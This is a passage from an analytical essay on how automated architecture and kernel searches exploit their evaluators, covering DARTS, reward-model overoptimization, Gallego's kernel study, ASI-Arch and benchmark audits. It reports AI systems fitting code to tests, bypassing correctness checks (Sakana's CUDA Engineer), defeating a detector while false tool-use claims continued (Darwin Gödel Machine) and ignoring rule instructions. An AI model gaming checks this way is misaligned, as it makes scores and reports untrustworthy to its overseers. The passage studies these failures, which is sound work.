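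The White comparison shows part of this effect. Besides random architectures, it tested the methods on variations of five good ones, which is closer to what many searches compare. The learned predictors did significantly worse on these variations, even though their training data also consisted of such variations, because the candidates were so alike that the predictors had little information to distinguish them.

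The obvious remedy is to train the K candidates with the highest predictions in full and choose among them by their real results. Wen and colleagues did this on NASBench-101 with a predictor fitted to N = 172 trained networks. After about 1,000 full trainings (N + K), the networks they chose did about as well on validation data as networks chosen from the whole NASBench-101 table. If N is too small, the predictor picks poor candidates, but if N takes up most of the budget, too few candidates can be trained in full, and a better predictor didn't make up for that.

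Training the finalists exposes designs that the predictor overrated, but it can't recover those the predictor underrated, because they never become finalists. The validation scores used to choose among the finalists are also noisy. Choosing the highest validation score among all 423,624 networks gives an average test accuracy of 94.18%, although the best network in the table has 94.32%. A larger K can even lower test accuracy by admitting more networks that score well in validation but worse on the test set.

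The team can also add the newly trained candidates to the predictor's data and refit it. In the example above, one trained network with eight skip connections would show that the rule fails. White and colleagues ran an evolutionary search this way. In each of 25 rounds, the search made variations of the five best architectures, used the predictor to choose 20, trained those and refitted the predictor on everything trained so far. Ning and colleagues found that predictors get better at distinguishing good architectures after several such rounds. However, this method requires a new set of full trainings every round, and it corrects each error only after the search has followed it.

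An ensemble can give some warning in advance. The team fits several predictors to the same data and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. It can then rank candidates by their average prediction minus a penalty for disagreement. The extra predictors take little compute compared with training networks. But the ensembles of three that White and colleagues used differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data, so all three could learn the same false rule about skip connections and their predictions would still agree. The penalty also lowers the rank of unfamiliar designs, including the good ones the search is meant to find.

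Combining different kinds of estimate protects better against shared mistakes. White and colleagues fed a training-free proxy and the losses from a short training run into a learned predictor. The combination did well at almost every budget, and in some settings its τ was 30% higher than the next best method's. But the short training run increases the compute needed to evaluate each candidate.

### The collapse of DARTS

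The best documented case of a search following its evaluator's errors comes from DARTS, a method that Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang published in 2018. DARTS uses shared weights, but it doesn't score candidates one at a time. Every connection in its search network carries a blend of all the allowed operations, and each operation's share of the blend is

share of operation o = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)

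where the sum runs over all the operations on that connection. If three operations each have α = 0, each has a share of one third. Raising the first one's α to 1 gives it a share of 58%.

Since the shares vary smoothly, DARTS can adjust them by gradient descent, the same method that trains a network's parameters. It alternates between improving the parameters on training data and the α values on validation data. At the end, it keeps only the operations with the largest shares, and researchers train the resulting network from scratch. The evaluator is therefore the validation loss of the blended network, used as a proxy for the accuracy of the final, unblended network.

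Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on four reduced search spaces in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*. Three were subsets of the original space and should have been easier, but DARTS filled almost all of their connections with skip connections. In the fourth, each connection could be either a convolution or Noise, an operation that replaces its input with random numbers. DARTS chose Noise for five of eight operations.

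A fifth space had only 81 architectures, so the researchers could train them all and find the best one. DARTS at first came close to it, but around the fortieth pass through the data its choices got worse, while the search network's validation error continued to converge. The usual defence against overfitting, stopping when validation error begins to rise, would therefore not have helped.

Random search is a useful comparison because it can also use shared weights but optimizes the estimated score much less aggressively. Across the first four search spaces and three image datasets, it beat DARTS in nine of twelve cases, and the three exceptions were all in the space with Noise. Optimizing that score more effectively often led to a worse network.

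Zela and colleagues trace the failure to sharpness. If the validation loss rises steeply when the α values move a little, the final step of discarding operations can land on a much worse network. They measured sharpness with the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second derivatives, which gives the curvature in the steepest direction. Across 24 architectures in one space, its correlation with test error was 0.867. Their early-stopping rule halts the search when this number rises by more than a third within five passes and goes back to the earlier architecture. Average test errors on CIFAR-10 fell in all four spaces:

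| Search space | DARTS | DARTS with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| 2 | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| 3 | 4.12% | 3.71% |
| 4 (with Noise) | 6.95% | 4.17% |

They instead recommend running the search four times with different strengths of regularization (restraints on how closely the network fits its training data), training the four resulting networks and keeping the best. This gave no gain on the original CIFAR-10 task, for which DARTS had been tuned, but it reduced the error on CIFAR-100, a harder set of images, from 20.6% to 18.0%.

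Zela and colleagues ran a search for networks that estimate depth from pairs of images. As they distorted the images more heavily during the search, the search network's validation error rose from 3.28 to 7.45, while the final network's test error fell from 3.37 to 2.33. Some of the rise was to be expected, because distorted images make the search network's task harder, but anyone choosing between these settings by search score would still have picked the one with the higher test error.

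Later work supports the claim that skip connections are the problem more than it supports the eigenvalue test. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) reports a strong correlation between test error and the share of skip connections over repeated DARTS runs. In *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021), a deeper search network made the problem worse, and DARTS picked skip connections for up to all 16 operations. But in *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020), the eigenvalue grew during searches that ended with good networks. Stopping a search at a fixed level of sharpness can therefore reject good architectures, as Chu, Wang and colleagues also warn in *DARTS-* (2020).

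Chu and colleagues address the cause instead. A skip connection probably helps the whole blended network train, and DARTS counts that help in the skip connection's favor, as if it would also benefit the final design. They add a separate skip connection that provides this help anyway, so that the candidate skip connection has to be selected for other reasons. *μDARTS* (2021) penalizes uncertainty by adding the variance of the network's predictions to the loss that the search minimizes. The eigenvalue then grew much more slowly, which is encouraging but, given the results with noise, weak evidence of better networks.

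### The over-optimization curve

DARTS shows that optimizing an estimate can do harm, but not how the harm grows with more optimization. The best measurements of that growth come from reward models, which are trained to predict which response to a prompt people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges because human judgments are expensive. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's judgments, optimized responses against a proxy, and then scored those responses with the gold model.

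One of their methods, best-of-n, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is the same operation as choosing the architecture with the highest predicted score from n candidates. The other method, reinforcement learning, trains the language model to produce responses with high proxy scores.

They express the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model's responses and the original model's. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another.) For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for n = 1,000 and 3.2 for n = 60,000. The gain in gold score, R, then follows

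best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In the best-of-n formula, α (unrelated to the α in DARTS) is the rate at which early optimization raises the gold score, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, half of what the initial slope would give at that d. Beyond this point, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000.

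Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, the standard safeguard in reinforcement learning, had only the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though this result may depend on the training settings.

The paper also predicts, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting the same distance into k stages and training a new reward model before each should raise the gain under reinforcement learning by β · d · ln k. This refitting would reduce the damage from moving outside the proxy's data but not the ordinary selection of noise, which the paper attributes to the α term. The predicted increase is not an experimental result, and each stage needs new judgments.

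*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length, a well-known source of error in these methods, did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and his co-authors found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to the smaller of d and √(ln M). Once d exceeds about √(ln M), the comparisons provide no more information for further optimization to use. They tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The formula explained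 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain with noise-free comparisons, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy model, a formula using ln M instead fitted about equally well.

Either way, the gain grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. In the theory, the gain from a proxy that makes ideal use of its data levels off and does not turn into a loss. The fall in the gold score therefore suggests that real reward models extrapolate badly, and that limited data is not the only problem.

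Aouad and colleagues mention earlier studies in which ensembles and pessimistic scoring reduced over-optimization. In the subtitle of one of those studies, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) state that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

All these experiments select text, so their values of α and β can't simply be applied to architectures. The useful finding for architecture search is that the best amount of optimization is finite and depends on how much data the predictor was trained on.

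### When a few errors are enormous

A small example shows why, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is quality plus an independent error. In the light-tailed case, the errors follow the same normal distribution. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance of an error above x is (0.6/x)³ for x above 0.6, so one candidate in 1,000 has an error above 6, and one in 8,000 has an error above 12. The average true quality of the candidates that pass a given score is then:

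| Score of at least | Light-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 6.1 | 0.3 |

If the evaluator's errors have light tails, a candidate that scores 6 is most likely about 3 points good and 3 points lucky, because 6 points of luck alone are extremely rare. Raising the score threshold therefore selects for quality as well as luck. If the errors have heavy tails, a high score comes far more often from one enormous error than from real merit combined with a moderate error. Raising the threshold then lowers the average quality of the selected candidates towards that of a candidate picked at random.

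*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, ever stricter selection ends with no gain in true quality. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, true quality keeps rising. The paper also shows that a KL penalty doesn't solve the heavy-tailed case, because a model can stay very close to the original and still get a huge average reward by very rarely producing a wildly overrated response. One response in a million with a reward of ten million adds 10 points to the average.

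A bounded score, such as benchmark accuracy, limits how large an error can be, but a bug can still give a worthless candidate a perfect score. A measured speed-up has no fixed maximum, so its errors can be arbitrarily large.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous and they could not search all possible responses. By their theorem, errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality should not produce the decline that Gao and his co-authors measured. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurs because the errors depend on quality. In their example, an evaluator makes large errors on mediocre candidates and none on good or bad ones. The highest scores then all go to mediocre candidates, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

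DARTS seems to be an example of search exploiting its evaluator's errors. The evaluator overrated skip connections in particular, and the final network got worse as the search chose more of them.

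## How searches that write code fit themselves to the test

DARTS could choose only from a short menu of operations, so when it failed, it produced a network that was bad everywhere. A search that writes code can produce something harder to spot, a program that does well under the conditions of the test and badly under others. A program can read the size of its input, its settings and the type of processor it runs on, and act accordingly:

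```
if size == 256:
    fast code, carefully tuned
else:
    slow code, never tuned
```

A search that measures only size 256 will score this program as highly as one that is fast at every size. The general version usually takes more work to write, and that work doesn't raise the score. Human programmers also write special cases for common inputs, often for good reasons. This becomes a problem when someone treats the score as evidence that the program is fast in general.

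### A search for faster kernels

The most detailed evidence comes from experiments in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, the paper that proves limits on how far feedback can inflate a score. Gallego had language models write GPU kernels, small programs that each do one heavy calculation on a graphics processor. He used two suites of tasks in Metal, Apple's language for programming GPUs. One has ten tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating fluids, and the other has twelve from cryptography, where every output must match a reference exactly.

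Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) completed 65 runs between them. A run starts from a working kernel and lasts 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model sees the best kernel so far and detailed results, then writes a new one. The loop keeps the new kernel only if its score rises. With three measured configurations, meaning three combinations of input size and other settings, the score is

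S = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3)

where each f is the kernel's speed on one configuration as a fraction of the most the hardware could sustain. A wrong answer on any of them makes S zero. Because S is a geometric mean, doubling the speed on the smallest job raises it by 26%, exactly as much as doubling the speed on the largest. One winning kernel, for a simulation of magnetic spins, was slower than the original on both of the larger measured grids and won on the smallest alone.

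Each task also has one held-out configuration, such as a new input size, a different modulus or data with a different distribution. Gallego ran the final kernel on it once, after the search. He counted a run as a gain if its kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations, and counted the gain as transferred if the kernel was also correct and at least 5% faster on the held-out one.

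Of the 53 gains, 16 (30%) did not transfer. Ten of those kernels were slower than the original on the held-out configuration, two gave wrong answers, and four ran at about the original speed. In three runs that Gallego traced round by round, the measured and held-out speeds moved together until code specialized for the test entered the winning kernel. After that, the measured speed kept rising, but on the held-out configuration the speed fell below its starting point or the kernel gave wrong answers.

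### Four ways to fit the test

Gallego sorted the failures by cause and found four ways in which kernels fitted the test, plus a harmless explanation for two cases:

| Cause | Cases | Example | Speed-up, measured | Speed-up, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only for the measured settings | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong in code the search never ran | 2 | LogUp, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | wrong answer |
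| Relied on the measured data's statistics | 3 | Bucket scatter, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Written for a held-out setting named in the task | 4 (all passed) | Keccak, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4× | 15.7× |
| No room left to improve | 2 | Number-theoretic transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40× | 1.01× |

The sumcheck task is one step of a cryptographic proof that involves a product of d functions. Every measured configuration had d = 2, while the held-out one had d = 3 and a different system of arithmetic. Opus 4.7 wrote a hand-tuned routine for d = 2 and a generic one for everything else. The task text forbade hard-coding such values, and the kernel met this rule because it read d at run time and then branched on it.

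Code can fit the test in this way without containing an "if" statement that a reviewer might find suspicious. In another cryptographic task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use small lookup tables. The measured configurations used the routine three times per thread (one of the many parallel strands of a GPU program), and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the original. The held-out configuration used it fifteen times per thread, which overflowed the processor's fastest memory, and the kernel ran at about a third of the original speed.

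On LogUp, a task that checks lookups in a table, Gemini wrote separate code for the arithmetic that only the held-out configuration used. That code contained a wrong constant, but it never ran during the search, so the error did not affect the score. GPT-5.5 wrote the same code with the right constant, and its kernel was 46 times faster on the measured configurations and 27 times faster on the held-out one.

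The bucket-scatter task sorts points into buckets. In the measured data, the points spread evenly, and Gemini's kernel assigned each bucket to one worker. In the held-out data, a single bucket received about 38% of the traffic, so the other workers waited for the one assigned to it. Opus 4.7's kernel was organized differently but also relied on even traffic, and its gain shrank from 8.36 times to 1.18 times, which still counted as a transfer.

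### Held-out settings named in the task

Four more kernels were fitted to the test but still passed. The text of three cryptographic tasks mistakenly included the held-out configuration. The text for Keccak, a standard hash function, identified SHAKE128 as the held-out variant, and Gemini wrote a branch specifically for it. The kernel ran 15.7 times faster on the held-out test, but that result is little evidence of how it would perform in settings the text didn't mention.

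Gallego reran those three tasks with all three models, once with the revealing text and once without it. With the text, four of the nine winning kernels had a branch dedicated to the held-out configuration, and without it, all four branches disappeared. One kernel in the runs without the text had a new branch, for a digest width that GPT-5.5 could have known from a public standard, but that kernel was well tuned for every width and its gain transferred.

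The effect on speed is much less clear. On a task from the Kyber encryption standard, GPT-5.5's held-out result fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times when the text no longer named the second modulus. Gallego interprets this as a failure that the disclosure had hidden. But on the same task, Opus and Gemini failed with the disclosure and transferred without it. Overall, seven of nine kernels passed with the disclosure and eight of nine without. With one run per condition, the experiment gives good evidence that the text caused the special branches, but it can't measure how much they helped.

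### What the 30% includes

Two of the 16 failures involved no fitting. Gemini's number-theoretic transform, an exact counterpart of the Fourier transform, improved mostly on small inputs. On the large held-out input, the original kernel was already running as fast as the chip could move data. Opus's simulation of sound waves met a similar limit, with the old and new kernels both at 97% of what the hardware allows, which left little room for a faster method to improve the result.

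Without those two, 14 of 53 gains (26%) failed because they fitted the test. Adding the four kernels written for a disclosed test raises this to 18, or 34%. But not all of the four needed their special branches to do well, so the 34% measures how many kernels fitted the test rather than how many had misleading speeds.

Most of the 37 transfers were real improvements. On a calculation with points on an elliptic curve, Opus's kernel read every property of the curve from its settings and ran 2.70 times faster on the measured curve and 2.71 times faster on a different one. Writing separate code for different sizes can also be harmless. Opus did this for three announced sizes of another hash function, tuned all three, and kept a modest gain on the held-out one. Still, the 5% threshold hides some large losses. Opus's LogUp kernel was 44 times faster on the measured configurations but 4.8 times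 faster on the held-out one, so it counts as a transfer by Gallego's rule even though the measured speedup greatly overstated the held-out one.

The 30% is a rough figure even for these tasks. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% interval would be about 20% to 44%. Gallego used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and normally one run per model and task. He later repeated three of Opus's runs. One repeat gave nearly identical speeds. In another, the sumcheck kernel again ran at about 0.89 times the original speed on the held-out configuration, though this time it had no special branch for d = 2 but had optimized only one kind of arithmetic. In the third, the model never beat the original kernel, so there was no gain to transfer.

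The causes are partly a matter of judgement. A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned them and had to cite specific code or measurements for each. A second model graded 21 cases without seeing the first model's grades, and the two agreed on 15 of them, or 18 on the simpler question of whether a case was benign. The failure rate also depends on the choice of held-out configurations. Several of Gallego's configurations change more than one thing at once, and milder changes would probably have produced fewer failures.

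*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found higher rates when it tested three models on KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU kernels, and ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design. In 73.8% of KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimizations, the visible score improved but performance on held-back tasks did not. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, so Gallego's short runs may understate the rate in longer searches.

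That study calls all these cases reward hacking, its term for raising a proxy without improving the real objective. Gallego's audit is a reason to be careful with the label, since a hardware limit can also stop a gain from carrying over, and some visible gains may be luck. The reward-hacking study also had the agent criticize its own changes. This cut the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 points in some settings, gave no consistent reduction on ALE-Bench and made some settings worse.

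### From kernels to architectures

Gallego studied kernels rather than neural architectures, and he leaves other domains to later work. He thinks the same failures could plausibly arise wherever the solutions are code that can read the settings the test passes to it. Part of the argument also applies to architecture search, because any search rewards performance only under the conditions it measures.

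An autoresearch agent, for instance, might find a layer width that happens to suit the processor it runs on. The change could raise the score in every repeat of the five-minute test but fail on other hardware, much like the multiplication routine that worked until a job used it fifteen times.

Untested code is another ordinary risk. The agent might add support for larger models or multiple processors, and a mistake in that code would go unnoticed as long as the search trains only small models on a single processor. ASI-Arch checks its generated architecture code for certain faults before training. An architecture can also depend on the statistics of its test data, for example by looking back only a few hundred words because the validation documents are short.

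It is harder for architecture code to recognize particular test questions. A kernel's behavior comes directly from its code, while a trained model's answers depend mostly on parameters learned from data. An agent could write code that inspects the model's input and handles some questions separately, but it would need to know something about those questions. If it sees only the average validation score, it can learn little about them.

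Repeated timings of three of Gallego's kernels varied by only 0.1% to 0.6%, so his search could reliably detect a small gain from specialization. Training results usually vary more from one random seed to the next, which hides small gains of this sort but leads the search to accept more gains that are due to chance. The 30% from the kernel experiments is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for architecture searches, even if the mechanism is the same.

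The same effect appears outside GPU kernels, in the design of computer hardware. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code, to design cache policies, the rules a processor uses to decide what to remove from its small, fast memory. Full simulations could take more than twelve hours, so the search scored candidates on at most 100 million instructions. Some gains from these short runs did not persist in longer ones. The researchers therefore validated the top candidates on a billion instructions, and the best policy for a standard set of programs still beat the previous best by 0.9%.

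People also fit designs to tests. Human researchers designed the previous best policy, Mockingjay, which beat a simple baseline by 7.0% on that standard set. Gupta and colleagues found it 9.5% slower than the baseline on traces of Google's workloads in a simulated four-core processor.

### Interfering with the score

The sumcheck kernel was 8.14 times faster on the configurations that Gallego measured, and a sound evaluator would give about the same result if the measurement were repeated. But when a candidate interferes with the scoring, its score is false even for the conditions of the test. It might bypass a correctness check or make the evaluator record work that never happened, and its gain would disappear under a sound evaluator.

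The remedies also differ. Testing on new configurations exposes a kernel that is fast only for d = 2. It may not expose interference, because the same faulty code could score the new configurations just as wrongly. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page in its AlphaEvolve guide, warns that the search may exploit the evaluation function and recommends checking winners on held-out data. This helps against interference only if something other than the flawed evaluator does the checking.

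An early policy from Gupta and colleagues seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%, but it did so through a loophole in the simulator that let the simulated processor skip some necessary work. The simulator had no way to check whether a result was correct, so it could not flag the policy, and a longer run would have rewarded the same shortcut.

The AI CUDA Engineer is the best known case among kernel searches. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced in February 2025 that this system could make programs run 10 to 100 times faster by writing kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors. Outside researchers could not reproduce the gains. The company admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the search could "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". In several cases, it had found a flaw in the evaluation code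 that let it avoid the correctness check.

Sakana's researchers then built a stricter benchmark. Their paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reports that cheating kernels could pass KernelBench's verification and show false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. These false speed-ups cover much of the range in the original announcement, so readers could not tell from its size whether a large speed-up was real or came from a broken measurement. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* has since listed common forms of reward hacking on the benchmark and made its tests more robust.

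Other researchers now check such kernels before relying on them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its results with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, it started with the fastest kernel recorded as correct. If a review found gaming or no new kernel code, it rejected that kernel and reviewed the next fastest. Sorting by speed puts the most suspicious kernels first, because a false speedup can be far larger than any real one.

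*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is closer to a search over AI designs. A coding agent rewrites its own code while its language model stays fixed. The system keeps an archive of versions and tends to pick ones that score well and have few descendants. The chosen version studies the logs of its own benchmark results, then proposes and adds a feature. The system then tests the new version. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

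Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher benchmark score means better coding ability, and so a better ability to improve the agent's own code. In a separate experiment, they asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they had not used. One version scored perfectly by defeating the detector, while the false claims continued. The researchers call this objective hacking, and they hid the checking functions from the agents to make it harder.

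An audit of widely used benchmarks suggests that weak evaluators are common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a coding agent that looks for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. They ran it on ten benchmarks in which AI agents write software, browse websites or operate computers. BenchJack had to follow each benchmark's official procedure and could use only the information and actions available to a model being tested. It found 219 distinct flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

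Repairs helped some benchmarks much more than others. After one round of patches, almost all the original exploits failed, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had better separation between the agent and the scoring. Three rounds of attack and repair brought their share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and two of them reached zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the others need to be redesigned, because patching their code cannot add the separation they lack.

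BenchJack was designed to break benchmarks, so its results measure how vulnerable they are, not how often ordinary agents exploit them. SWE-bench Verified was one of the vulnerable ones, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on it does not by itself rule out cheating, though the vulnerability is not evidence that the system cheated. Wang and colleagues cite a reported case from the same family of tests, in which a model called IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% but had copied existing solutions for about a quarter of its correct answers.

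### Gaming without instructions

Gallego asked the models for faster kernels without telling them to game the test, and the task text required code that would work for whatever settings it received. But the prompts also included the scoring formula, and the feedback showed the speed on each measured configuration and nothing about any others. The models therefore had the information they needed to aim at the test.

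Selection can produce this behavior without any intention. Suppose a program changes kernels at random, without any information about the benchmark. Some changes speed up every configuration, and others speed up only the measured ones. The loop keeps both kinds, so the second kind will accumulate if it is easier to find. Gallego also reports similar gaming in another automated research loop by a small evolution-strategy optimizer, a method based on random variation.

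Language models don't propose changes at random, though, and some of their explanations mention the benchmark. Opus 4.7 described its sumcheck change as a fast path for "the benchmark case". GPT-5.5 justified a special case for one grid size by noting that "the benchmark sizes are already known". These models evidently took the test conditions into account. But the remarks are weak evidence of any wish to deceive, because the models explained the choice openly, and a programmer who adds a fast path for the most common input would say much the same.

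In other cases, the explanations contain no warning. Opus worked on the multiplication routine for ten rounds without mentioning the held-out mode in which its kernel would run at a third of the original speed. Gallego's auditor could use a model's stated reasoning as supporting evidence but had to base each grade on the code and measurements.

Gallego's experiment doesn't quite establish his conclusion that selection pressure alone produces the gaming, because it has no comparison group. The models learned from human code, which is full of fast paths, so they might write the same special branches without any selection if someone asked them once for a fast kernel and showed them the three test configurations. The rise from 26.4% to 57.8% in the second kernel study suggests that repeated selection makes the problem worse, though real improvements may also become harder to find as a search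 goes on.

Telling models to behave well gives limited protection. Gupta and colleagues told their models to respect a strict limit on hardware storage "honestly" or face disqualification, but the models still occasionally ignored instructions and broke the competition's rules. The researchers had to check the final designs by hand. They note that such simulators date from a time when only people used them and did so in good faith.

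## How well searched designs do on tests the search never used

About 30% of the gains in Gallego's kernel search disappeared on a single new configuration. The nearest equivalent for neural architectures comes from ASI-Arch, a system in which language models design new language-model architectures, write the code and analyze the results. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that the system found 105 designs that beat the human-made designs used for comparison. They also tested the best five on six benchmarks the search had not used, and concluded that the gains are "not artifacts of overfitting". Their published results support this conclusion only weakly.

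### How ASI-Arch scores and filters candidates

In a standard language model, the attention mechanism compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. ASI-Arch searched within linear attention, a family of designs that keep a compressed memory of the text instead, so the work grows only in proportion to its length. The search started from one such design, DeltaNet, and gave each candidate a fitness with three equal parts:

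fitness = (1/3) × [σ(loss gain) + σ(benchmark gain) + judge's rating]

Both gains are relative to the baseline. The judge is a language model that rates a design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet fixed at 5. The system then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which flattens out as x grows. A gain of zero gives 0.5, and gains of one, two and three units give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The flattening keeps any single metric from dominating the score and limits how much a bug that produces an absurdly good result can add.

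However, the cap also changes what the search optimizes. After about 900 experiments, the best candidates were already on the flat part of the curve, so further gains in loss and accuracy barely raised their fitness, and the judge's rating counted for more. Xu, Liu and colleagues intended this so that the later search would favor principled and varied designs. They point out that the judge's ratings kept rising throughout the run, but a search that selects for high ratings will raise them whether or not the designs improve.

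The most dangerous bug in this setting is a leak, where faulty code lets a language model use later tokens to predict the next one. The model can then get an excellent loss by copying the answer. ASI-Arch has several checks for this. Before training, automated code analysis and a language model check that the code hides later tokens. The system then discards any candidate whose training loss is more than 10% below the baseline's, since a gain that large is probably due to a leak. For larger models, it also changes the later tokens in a text and verifies that the model's internal values for earlier tokens stay the same. This last test is the most direct, but it runs only after the main search, so a small leak could still have influenced which designs became parents.

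The main search ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet and passed the filters. The researchers retrained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the human designs at that size. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

### Five designs on six new benchmarks

The table shows how many points each design's average accuracy is above or below DeltaNet's at 1.3 billion parameters. The eight search benchmarks are the ones ASI-Arch used during its search, except for two that measure perplexity.

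| Design | Eight search benchmarks | Six new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| PathGateFusionNet | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| HierGateNet | +0.83 | +0.66 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | +0.19 |
| *Average of the five* | *+0.77* | *+0.29* |
| Mamba2 (human design) | +0.71 | −0.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human design) | −0.67 | −0.46 |

The five designs' average gain falls from +0.77 on the search's own benchmarks to +0.29 on the new ones, so they keep a bit more than a third of it. This is mildly encouraging, because we would expect no gain on the new benchmarks if the search had only overfitted to its own. Overfitting also isn't the only possible reason for the drop, since Mamba2, which this search did not design, loses its whole advantage on the new benchmarks.

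The new benchmarks may show smaller differences between architectures. The three human designs (DeltaNet, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet) span 1.38 points on the search benchmarks and 0.46 on the new ones, a third as much. If every difference shrank by that factor, a gain of 0.77 would become about 0.26, close to what the five designs gained. Three designs are too few to estimate the factor reliably, but overfitting isn't needed to explain the drop.

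The results also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Compared with Mamba2 instead of DeltaNet, the five designs gain only 0.06 points on the search benchmarks but 0.42 on benchmarks the search never used. Overfitting would produce the opposite pattern, with larger gains on the search benchmarks.

Differences this small are hard to interpret because some of the benchmarks have few questions. Scores on QA4MRE, a reading-comprehension test, are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests that it has 120 questions. If so, one question moves the six-benchmark average by 0.14 points. All five designs got one or two fewer questions right than DeltaNet, and without this test their average gain would be +0.61 instead of +0.29. Dropping a test after seeing its results would be wrong, but a conclusion about overfitting can't be very secure if leaving out one small test doubles the gain.

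Xu, Liu and colleagues emphasize that their best model, FusionGatedFIRNet, gained an average of 0.97 points over DeltaNet across all 14 benchmarks, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. FusionGatedFIRNet scored highest of the five models on this same average, so selection inflates its gain somewhat. The new benchmarks were held out from the search, but they helped decide which model was "best". The five models gained 0.56 points on average.

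The comparison also gives each design the same amount of training text rather than the same computing time. In the researchers' speed tests, the five designs processed 3,426 to 4,168 tokens per second during training, against 5,063 for DeltaNet. In the time it takes to train one of them, DeltaNet could train on 21% to 48% more text, which might close some of the gap. The loss and benchmark parts of the fitness didn't measure speed, so the search discouraged slower designs only through the judge's rating and a rule against designs more than twice as slow as the baseline.

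### What the small models predicted

The search made most of its choices with very small models and small tests. At 20 million parameters, ASI-Arch used only 500 questions from each benchmark. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / N )

With p = 0.5 and N = 500, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Averaging seven such benchmarks reduces it to about 0.8 points. These figures apply only to the 20-million stage, because the larger models answered the full benchmarks.

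The ASI-Arch paper lists the 105 successful designs' average scores on seven benchmarks, at both 20 million and 340 million parameters. At the smaller size, the averages have a standard deviation of about 1 point across designs, hardly more than the sampling error. This comparison slightly overstates the noise in the differences between designs, because all the designs share part of that error. Scores this noisy should predict little about a larger model.

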